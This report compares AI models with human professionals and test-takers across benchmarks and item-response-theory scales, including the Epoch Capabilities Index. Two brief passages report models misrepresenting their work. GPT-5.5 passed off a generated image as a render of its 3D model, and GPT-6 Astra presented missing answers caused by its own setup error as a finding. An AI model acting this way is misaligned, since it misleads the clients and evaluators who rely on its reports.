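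Other professionals then compare a model's deliverable with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score as of February 2026, winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14%. If a tie counts as half a win, as in chess, its score is 67%, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 Elo points over the experts.

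That result puts the model somewhat above the typical expert who took part, at least on these tasks. It doesn't establish a percentile among professionals, because each task has only one human deliverable, and a model can win because the task suits it or because that expert did poor work. OpenAI also developed the benchmark and runs the official evaluations. Brand and Burnham note that about 5% of the tasks ask for forecasts or analyses of periods that have since passed, which may make those tasks easier.

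Later scores are hard to compare with this one. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer assignments (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). That gain doesn't show how the model compares with professionals.

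Models do far worse on the Remote Labor Index. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2025) built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animations, music and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI system receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

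The best system passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In July 2026 The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. That score covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. The current score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, with a margin of error of about five points.

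Some of the increase comes from better testing conditions. Early systems had a one-hour limit in some setups and a budget of $30 per project. The recent ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that critiqued the work until it passed or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150, against $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run. Scores are still rising, so the index does not show a plateau below professional level.

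### Why the two tests disagree

In early 2026, the same model could look like a match for professionals on one test and almost useless on the other:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by experts for the test | Real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
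| What judges decide | Which of two deliverables is better | Whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% wins and ties | 2.5% of projects passed |

(GPT-5.2 used a higher reasoning setting on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index, which accounts for some of the gap but surely not most of it.)

Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores on the Remote Labor Index to longer projects and to current models' weakness with images, sound and video. The second explanation has better support, because when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took people, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

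The software may also have limited the models. Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux computers the evaluators used, so models had to work with less capable programs. But Claude Opus 4.5 had more software and more time than the first systems and still passed only about 4% of projects.

Many freelance projects also require several files that must all be right. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client rejects it if any one of them is bad. A model that gets each part right 97% of the time would pass 74% of such projects, while one that gets each part right 85% of the time would pass only 20%. A judge who compares two reports can prefer the better one even if both contain a mistake. Scale Labs found that 36% of the failed projects it analyzed were incomplete and 18% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. The most common problem was simply poor quality, at 46%. (A project could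 have more than one problem.)

Scores also depend on how closely the judges look. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but came from an image generator. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched those of human evaluators. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed.

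Neither test includes the median adult. Most adults can't make a 3D model of a ring or animate an advertisement, so they would probably pass fewer of the freelance projects than Fable 5 does. The freelancers had each worked at least 2,000 hours on Upwork. A second freelancer wouldn't pass every project either, since the evaluators would sometimes prefer the original work. No second freelancer was scored, so the gap between 15.8% and the median freelancer's result is unknown, though it is very likely large.

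### The objection from employment

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed models and groups of people on one scale and concluded that frontier models had passed average humans in late 2022 and domain experts in 2025 on technical and scientific benchmark skills. A commenter replied that this clearly can't be true in some sense, because average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. Critics of human comparisons often raise this objection, reasoning that if a model really were better than the median person, employers would hire it instead.

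The researchers answered that their result covers only the benchmark tasks, on which experts working under time limits scored lower than the leading models. This doesn't mean that a model can replace the experts at work, where problems are ambiguous, take longer and involve other people.

Both sides are partly right, because they mean different things by what a person "can do". Employment is irrelevant if the phrase means answering test questions, but the objection is strong if it means doing a job for a year, because even the tests of paid work leave out much of what a job involves. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the model receives one complete set of instructions and submits one finished product, whereas a worker also asks what the client meant, finds out which files are out of date and revises the work after feedback. The Remote Labor Index also excludes physical work and projects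 that require direct contact with clients.

Employment is an imprecise measure of ability, however. An employer may keep a person because the model does 18 of the job's 20 tasks well and the other two badly, because the law requires someone to take responsibility, or because the company hasn't yet reorganized its work. People still play chess professionally, two decades after programs surpassed them. The economic data are consistent with either models that lack ability or slow adoption. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), seven of 12 indicators showed no evidence that AI was transforming the economy as of May 2026. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in that finding.

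A more direct test is to give models an organization's regular work. Epoch AI did this with its own tasks, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper counts that as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

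The mistakes were often errors of judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models tested later, including the two with the highest ECI scores, also fell short of the employee standard.

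These results don't show that the median adult would do better. Epoch AI hires researchers and designers, and someone without their training would probably meet fewer than 65% of the requirements on many of the same tasks. The results also illustrate how a model can outscore specialists on tests without being able to take over their jobs. Epoch AI has already dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now automates part of that step, and its employees do the rest.

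## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for models

The IRT formula gives each item a single difficulty value, b, for all test-takers. Putting people and models on one scale therefore assumes that roughly the same items are hard for both. If they aren't, a model's estimated ability and percentile depend on which items happened to be on the test.

The assumption that tasks hard for people are also hard for models matters when someone uses a model's result on one test to predict its performance on other questions. Comparing the model with people on a single fixed test doesn't require it. If a model answers more questions correctly than 70% of the people who took the same exam, that is true whichever questions it got wrong.

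### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

A test has measurement invariance if a test-taker's chance of giving each answer depends only on ability and not on group membership. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x stands for the answers, w for the trait that the test measures, v for the group, and F for the probability distribution. The condition means that once we know a test-taker's ability, knowing whether it is a person or a model doesn't help predict the answers. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparisons between populations are not valid unless this condition holds. Its worked example is a personality test, but the same condition applies to tests of ability.

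An item that violates the condition has differential item functioning (DIF): two test-takers of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly because they belong to different groups. In uniform DIF, the item's difficulty differs between groups by the same amount at every level of ability (*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, 2025). Suppose an item has difficulty −1 for people and 1 for models. Under the Rasch model, which sets a = 1 and c = 0 in the formula, a person of ability 0 has a 73% chance of answering correctly and a model of ability 0 has a 27% chance.

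DIF analysis can find items that are harder or easier for models than the rest of the test would suggest, but it can't detect a shift in difficulty that all the items share. Only the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, affects the answers, so if every item were one unit harder for models, the results would look the same as if the models had one unit less ability. Detecting such a shift would require some items known to be equally hard for people and models, and it isn't obvious which items those would be.

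### Equal totals, opposite patterns

Suppose a person and a model take a four-item test, and the difficulties come from people's answers:

| Item | Difficulty for people | Chance of success at ability 0 | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an analog clock | −2 | 88% | Right | Wrong |
| Count overlapping circles in a drawing | −1 | 73% | Right | Wrong |
| Apply an unfamiliar tax rule | 1 | 27% | Wrong | Right |
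| Answer a graduate-level chemistry question | 2 | 12% | Wrong | Right |
| Total | | | 2 | 2 |

In the Rasch model, the ability estimate depends only on the total score, so both test-takers get θ = 0. At that ability, the formula gives the person's pattern of answers a probability of 41% and the AI model's pattern 0.1%.

The shared score doesn't show that the two can do entirely different things. Anyone who saw only the θ of 0 would expect the model to read 88% of clocks correctly. The tie also depends on the mix of items. On a test with 30 items like the first two and 10 like the last two, the person would win by 30 to 10, and reversing the proportions would reverse the result. Versions of IRT in which the parameter a differs between items take some account of the pattern of answers, but they still produce only one number per test-taker.

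### Whether models fail where people fail

Research on this subject covers three things that are easy to confuse: whether models fail on the same items as people, whether they can predict which items people will fail, and whether they can imitate a weaker test-taker. Only the first bears directly on whether people and models belong on one scale, because a model could do the other two without finding the same items hard. A good mathematics teacher, for example, can predict which fraction questions her pupils will get wrong, and could answer them as a weak pupil would, though she finds none of them hard.

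*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, an early large study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (Nature, 2024), tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. The models made more mistakes on items that people expected to be hard, so human and model difficulty were related. But the models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, including the easiest, and larger, more heavily trained versions improved mainly on the hard items.

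Those models are now old, and later researchers have used difficulty values from real exams. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models the questions from four exams and estimated each question's difficulty by fitting the Rasch model to their answers. They compared these difficulties with those measured on human test-takers, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

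| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation | Hardest third for people: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for people: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

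Many questions that people find hard are easy for models, but the reverse is rare. A model that does well on the hard questions in these exams therefore very probably does well on the easy ones too. This is more reassuring than the Nature study, but the two results are compatible, because a question counts as hard for models here only if more than half of them miss it, so occasional mistakes don't show up.

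The low correlation on the medical exam is partly a ceiling effect. Of the exam's questions, 76% were solved by at least 19 of the 21 models, which left few failures to use in ranking the questions by difficulty. The questions people found hardest were slightly harder for the models too. The share solved by at least 19 models was 70% in the hardest third and about 78% in the rest.

Ceilings can't fully explain the moderate correlation, because it also appears on questions that models often fail. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 advanced mathematics questions to 35 models, which scored from 13% to 95%. Difficulty estimated from the models' answers had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the questions' human-centered difficulty ratings. Kendall's coefficient, a related measure, was 0.25, which means that when two questions had different ratings, the one rated harder was also harder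 for the models about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The ratings are a weak point of this study because no students took the 2,000 questions. They follow a standard from Art of Problem Solving, which teaches competition mathematics, and reflect how much reasoning a question seems to need. A language model may have assigned them. The 0.34 is therefore weaker evidence about people than the exam results are.

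Measurement error also lowers all these correlations, because a few dozen models give only a rough estimate of how hard an item is for models in general. The standard correction is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of difficulty values, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no error. If the reliabilities were 0.6 for models and 0.9 for people, a true correlation of 0.46 would appear as 0.34.

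Agreement can be much closer on a narrow test. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of algebra questions in which difficulty estimates from GPT-3.5's answers had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human difficulty. The estimates put the questions in nearly the right order, but they were off by about 1.9 units on questions whose difficulties ran only from −2 to 2, so they would have been useless for working out what percentage of people could solve each one.

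Models and people also tend to choose different wrong answers. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compares the two on 502 reading questions and finds a correlation of 0.315 between how often models and people picked each wrong option. The choices are related, but too weakly to suggest that models usually share people's misconceptions.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) shows that agreement among human graders doesn't predict how well models grade the same short answers. The section is headed "Human item difficulty does not explain LLM difficulty", but it covers only the difficulty of grading the answers, so it doesn't show whether models would have trouble answering the questions.

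### Cases in which the order is reversed

Reading analog clocks is the clearest current example of a task that is easy for people and hard for models. As of March 2026, the best model still misread about half of the clocks in ClockBench, which people seldom misread. By contrast, the best models beat experts on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, where non-experts do no better than guessing.

The best scores on the two tests may come from different models, but no model tested on the clocks did well, even if it did well on the science questions. A scale based on human difficulty would predict that a model that beats experts on GPQA Diamond can read almost every clock.

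Reversals of this kind were almost absent from the exams in the previous table, which are entirely or mostly text. The known reversals mostly involve images, physical work or unfamiliar environments, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games before models improved at them. The type of input and the setting may therefore matter more than how much thought a task takes a person.

Some apparent reversals come from faults in the test. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a 21-question physics test that 267 first-year students had taken. GPT-5.2 got one question wrong in 97% of its runs, although 87% of the students got it right. The cause was a problem with the English translation given to the model, so the model and the students did not answer the same question, and the reversal is not good evidence about ability.

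Success rates on single questions also look more extreme across repeated runs of one model than across a group of people. In *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023), ChatGPT got some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, while the students' success rates were less extreme. Thirty runs of one model are not equivalent to 30 students, because the runs all draw on the same knowledge while the students know different things.

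### Whether models can predict which items people fail

A model might predict well which questions people find hard, even if it fails on different ones itself. Li, Chen and colleagues also tested this, by showing each model the question with its correct answer and asking for a difficulty rating. The rank correlation between these ratings and the real difficulty for people averaged 0.28 over all models and exams. GPT-4.1 did best, with 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34.

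Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that models' own failures match human difficulty even less well than the models' predictions of that difficulty do. Their data support this only for the better predictors, because the four correlations based on the models' answers average 0.28, the same as the typical model's predictions.

Stronger models tend to rate questions as easier than they are. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had models sort questions from a college admission test into easy, medium and hard. GPT-4.1 scored highest among these models, with a weighted kappa of 0.578, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model trained on questions with known difficulty levels, reached 0.625. The more advanced GPT-5.4 underestimated difficulty and did very badly on the hard questions.

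Difficulty is hard to predict partly because a question's text contains limited information about it. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) cites an attempt to predict difficulty from the wording and content of 12,038 medical questions, which achieved a correlation of only 0.32. Zhou, Liu and colleagues report that human experts' estimates also agree only moderately with measured difficulty. A model's poor prediction is therefore weak evidence that it misunderstands people.

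Li, Chen and colleagues also report that the models' difficulty ratings barely predicted which questions the models themselves would get wrong, which they call a lack of introspection. But the models were estimating difficulty for students. If students and models fail on different questions, even ratings that perfectly predicted the students' mistakes would predict the models' mistakes poorly.

### Whether models can imitate weaker test-takers

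Test designers would like to replace some of their human trials with models that act as examinees. But in experiments by Li, Chen and colleagues, simply telling a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 went from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT mathematics, and GPT-4o did slightly better on a medical exam with the instruction than without it.

More detailed instructions work better. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated classrooms of students answering 631 multiple-choice questions from a US national mathematics assessment. They gave each simulated student a grade and one of the assessment's four achievement levels, with a description of what students at that level can do. The share of simulated students who answered a question correctly correlated with the real share at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76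 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

Google's Gemma models, which were relatively weak at mathematics, gave the best results. This makes the correlations harder to interpret, because the Gemma models answered 56% to 83% of the questions correctly on their own, so some of the mistakes they made as students may have been real. But weaker models didn't always do better. Llama-3-8B answered 81% correctly and reached correlations of only 0.42 to 0.44, while Qwen3-4B answered 93% correctly and reached about 0.6.

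Zhou, Liu and colleagues gave models a more specific description of what each simulated student couldn't do. They used 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered and a list of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. They told the model which of these skills each simulated student had mastered. Without this information, the difficulties calculated from Gemini 3.0 Flash's answers had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the difficulties for the real students. The correlation rose to 0.86 with randomly assigned skills, and to 0.90 with skills in the same proportions as among the real students.

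Much of this improvement comes from the profiles themselves. If each simulated student has a 50% chance of having mastered any given skill, and solving a problem takes every skill it involves, then half of the students should solve a one-skill problem, a quarter a two-skill problem and an eighth a three-skill problem. A model that follows the instructions will reproduce this order even if it can easily solve all 15 problems. The result is useful to test designers, but it is not evidence that the problems that are hard for schoolchildren are also hard for Gemini.

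Simulated people also can't yet replace real ones in finding the median human, because simulations tend to leave out the weakest people. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared a survey of 6,245 Korean adults with the answers of 1,300 simulated adults of matching age, sex, education and region. Both groups rated how well they could do various tasks on computers and phones. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86.3% chose the lowest answer to every computer question. None of the simulated adults did. The survey measured self-reported skill, not performance, but a median based on the simulated answers about computers would have been much too high.

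### What a moderate correlation still permits

A correlation of 0.34 is too low to predict a model's result on a single item from how hard people find it, but it can be enough to compare large groups of items. Suppose one item is harder for people than another by one standard deviation. If human and model difficulty are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.34, there is a 60% chance that the same item is also harder for models. For two sets of 50 items whose average difficulty for people differs by the same amount, the chance that the harder set is also harder for models rises to about 96%, because averaging cancels out most of the item-to-item variation that human difficulty doesn't explain.

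They cancel only if they are independent. When Li, Xu and colleagues grouped their questions by difficulty rating and averaged the models' accuracy at each level, the rank correlation between difficulty and accuracy was still only −0.52 (negative because accuracy falls as difficulty rises). Ten levels would give a correlation of about this size if 34 of the 45 possible pairs were in the expected order. This may be because some levels contained few questions, or because the levels differed in subject matter as well as difficulty.

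If models are unusually bad at a whole kind of task, testing them on more items of that kind doesn't show how well they do other kinds. An average over 1,000 clocks would measure more precisely how well a model reads clocks, but not how well it answers chemistry questions. A single scale of difficulty is therefore most defensible within a narrow kind of task, such as algebra questions in text form, where a model's success tends to fall as the questions get harder for people.

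Separate ability scores for different kinds of task are safer than a single score, which can hide a weakness like GPT-4o's in mathematics on Brazil's entrance exam.

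## Fitting models and groups of people in one statistical model

Most AI models have been tested on only a few benchmarks, so no single benchmark ranks them all. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this with a statistical model that estimates the abilities of AI models and the difficulties of benchmarks together. Other researchers have since included groups of people in the same kind of statistical model, which puts people and AI on one scale. They had only a few scores for most groups, so some of their results depend heavily on assumptions.

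### From an incomplete table of scores to one scale

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths are missing.

They assume that every score follows the IRT formula without a guessing floor, and with a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

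score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a low slope, because scores on it rise slowly as models improve.

The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, so the formula predicts 50% for every score in the table. It then adds up the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores, and adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to make that sum smaller. It repeats this until further adjustments no longer help. A small penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates. The fit takes a few seconds.

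The zero of any IRT scale is arbitrary, and so is the unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore fix WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark, at difficulty 0 and slope 1, and measure everything else relative to it.

The method can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they took. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one, and both scored 73%. A third model took both tests. If every slope is 1 and the easy test has difficulty 0, the formula gives these results, with predictions for the missing scores in parentheses:

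| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73% | (12%) | 1 |
| Linking model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New model | (98%) | 73% | 4 |

The linking model's 88% on the easy test puts it two units above that test's difficulty, and its 27% on the hard test puts it one unit below that test's difficulty. The hard test therefore has difficulty 3, and the new model, one unit above that, has capability 4. The two 73% scores correspond to capabilities three units apart.

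This comparison depends entirely on the linking model. If the linking model had scored 38% on the hard test, the new model's estimated capability would be 3.5. Different testers often run models with different software and settings, so errors of this size are plausible. Ho and colleagues reduce the problem by excluding models with scores on three or fewer tests, so that many models link each pair of tests and their errors partly cancel.

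On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77, o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best model's capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, and the rate was nearly always between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks.

The estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are less reliable because nearly all models score close to zero on them, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the results. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the split adds no new data.

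One number per model predicts most scores fairly well, but some of the errors are systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a geography test that uses images. A single scale therefore misses some differences between AI models, even before people are added.

### The index in its current form

Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian version, described in its *Methodology*. The new fit gives a range of plausible values for each capability instead of one best value. Scores scatter around the formula's predictions, most widely near 50% and least near 0% or 100%, and each benchmark has its own level of noise. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near either end give little information about its capability. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*,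 the index now covers 41 benchmarks.

Epoch AI then converts the results to a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. In the original paper, these models are 0.68 or 0.84 units apart, depending on the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One unit therefore equals roughly 24 to 29 points, and 0.55 units a year equals roughly 13 to 16 points a year, which is consistent with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports since September 2024.

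A benchmark's slope affects how quickly it seems to go from hard to solved. ARC-AGI and a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. If the best models gain 14 points a year, that takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

Epoch AI cautions that an ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values. A value of 150 doesn't show whether a model is above or below the median human, because the data includes no people.

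### Groups of people as test-takers

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (March 2026) adds people to the original model. The lab took human scores from earlier studies, sorted them into groups by expertise, and entered each group in the table as if it were another AI model. An "average human" is a crowd worker or other non-specialist, and a "skilled generalist" has an advanced education in a different field. "Domain experts" are specialists at PhD level or experienced professionals, and "top performers" are people with exceptional results. "Committees" are groups whose answers were pooled.

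The researchers removed eight of the 38 benchmarks because people find them easy while models have found them hard. ARC-AGI, SimpleBench and WinoGrande were among them. With the remaining benchmarks they got this scale:

| Group | Capability | Human scores behind it | When the trend in AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% | February 2024 |
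| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | No date given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% | October 2027 (projected) |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81, between the domain expert and the committee. The dates show when a straight line through the three best models of each period crosses a group's value, not when a particular model first beat the group.

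The average human's position of 0.55 rests on two scores from different groups of crowd workers, and the scores are hard to reconcile. ScienceQA, a test of school science, had a difficulty of 0.776 on the original scale. At that difficulty, a test-taker at 0.55 should get fewer than half of the questions right, but the crowd workers got 88.4%. On MMLU, the other group did only a little better than guessing. The value of 0.55 is a compromise between the high score on ScienceQA, which is an easy test, and the low score on MMLU, which is a hard one.

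The values for the other groups have problems too:

- The committee's 79.6% on PRBench Finance is the rate at which human experts agreed with each other. It doesn't measure how well they did the finance tasks.
- The MATH scores come from one PhD student and one three-time Olympiad gold medalist who answered questions of all levels. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab entered them as scores on level 5, the hardest, which probably makes both groups look more capable than they are.
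- The top performer's other score, on GeoBench, belongs to the best player of a geography game. GeoBench is also one of the benchmarks that the single scale predicts badly.

The projected date of October 2027 has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but this leaves out uncertainty about the 4.53, which is based on those two people. The four dates imply that models gain about 0.82 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the original paper. Part of the difference may come from the changed set of benchmarks, which can stretch the scale. At 0.55 units a year on the lab's scale, models would go from GPT-5's 2.81 to 4.53 by about autumn 2028.

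A straight-line projection also depends on the shape of the curve that turns capability into scores. With the S-shaped curve, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark takes twice as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fit the scores just as well. With that line, going from 88% to 98% takes less than half the gain needed to go from 50% to 73%. The scores therefore don't determine which gains in capability are large, and progress that looks steady on one scale could speed up or slow down on the other.

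The raw scores alone show that the best models score far higher than crowd workers on MMLU, so none of this puts the main result for technical tests in doubt. The statistical model adds dates and the distances between groups, which are much less certain.

### How the average human came out above the experts

When the researchers kept all 38 benchmarks, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. A small example with two tests reproduces this error.

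Suppose models find a set of everyday puzzles hard and a set of science questions easier. There are far more models than groups of people in the data, so the models' scores largely determine the difficulties. Say these are 3 for the puzzles and 1 for the science questions, with both slopes at 1. Researchers have tested average people only on the puzzles and the other two groups only on the science questions:

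| Group | Everyday puzzles (difficulty 3) | Science questions (difficulty 1) | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 90% | Not tested | 5.2 |
| Skilled generalist | Not tested | 22% | −0.3 |
| Domain expert | Not tested | 80% | 2.4 |

Solving puzzles that are hard for models greatly raises the average human's estimated ability, even though nearly all people can solve them. Experts would solve them too, but they weren't tested on these puzzles, so their estimates don't get the same increase.

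The gaps in the real data follow the same pattern, because researchers mostly give easy tests to ordinary people and hard tests to experts. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a table with systematic gaps needs either a model that handles the missing data explicitly or a way of filling the gaps that accounts for why they exist.

The lab's researchers tried filling in some of the missing scores by hand, giving generalists and experts 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved above the average human, whose position still seemed too high. The researchers think the remaining error probably comes from missing scores for average people on hard tests.

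Missing scores are only part of the problem. Suppose in the example the average human scores 20% on the science questions, and the other two groups score 95% on the puzzles. A least-squares fit to the full table gives 4.0 for the average human, 4.4 for the generalist and 5.5 for the expert. The order is now right, but a capability of 4.0 implies a score of 95% on the science questions, where the average human scored 20%. A single capability number cannot represent someone who does well on the test that is harder for models and badly on the easier one.

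Removing the eight benchmarks avoids this but also removes many of the tasks on which ordinary people compare best with AI. The December 2022 date therefore applies only to technical and scientific tests, as the researchers say. It can't show whether models had passed the average person at everyday reasoning or visual puzzles.

### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 the same researchers published a version in which every test-taker has four abilities. The expected score is

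c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

The four θ values are the test-taker's abilities. The four a values, called loadings, are always positive and set how much each ability counts on a given benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty, d, is the weighted sum of abilities that gives a score halfway between c and 100%. As in Epoch AI's current version, the fit is Bayesian and each benchmark has its own noise level.

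The researchers fix the guessing floor, c, in advance for each benchmark. This floor matters most for the weakest test-takers. Crowd workers scored 34.5% on MMLU, which is what a group would get if it knew about 13% of the answers and guessed the rest. With a slope of 1, accounting for guessing lowers their estimated ability by 1.3 units.

A statistical model with several abilities can describe people and AI models whose strengths are opposite. Suppose an average person has an ability of 2 at puzzles and −2 at science, and an AI model has −2 at puzzles and 2 at science. They take a puzzle test that depends only on the puzzle ability and a four-option science test that depends only on the science ability, both with d = 0. The person scores 88% on the puzzles and 34% on the science test, while the AI model scores 12% and 91%.

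Because the formula adds the abilities up, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The person and the model in the example would both score 50% on a test that weighted puzzles and science equally and had no guessing floor. Letting one ability make up for another may be unrealistic for tasks that need several skills at once. The researchers also tried a version in which a test-taker needs every relevant ability, but repeated runs didn't converge on an answer.

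There are too few scores to determine all these numbers. Only 6% of the table is filled in, and the fit must estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Repeated runs produced two different sets of abilities that matched the scores about equally well. The researchers therefore added two assumptions.

One assumption sets a strict order among the human groups. A domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist on all four abilities, and a committee must be at least as good as one of its members. The assumption doesn't specify the size of the gaps, and it leaves some pairs unranked, such as top performers and committees of experts. The other assumption, about AI models, is looser. Each new release in a family, such as Claude Opus, is likely to be better than the one before, with a larger expected gain after a longer interval, but the scores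 can override this assumption.

With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, which the researchers call axes and named after the benchmarks that depend on them most. But the runs still disagreed about where people belong on them. Six runs agreed on one solution and four on another:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models in the six runs | Best models in the four runs |
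|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, a visual physics test (VPCT) | Above the average human, near the skilled generalist, below experts | Below the average human |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP | Above every human group | Above every human group |
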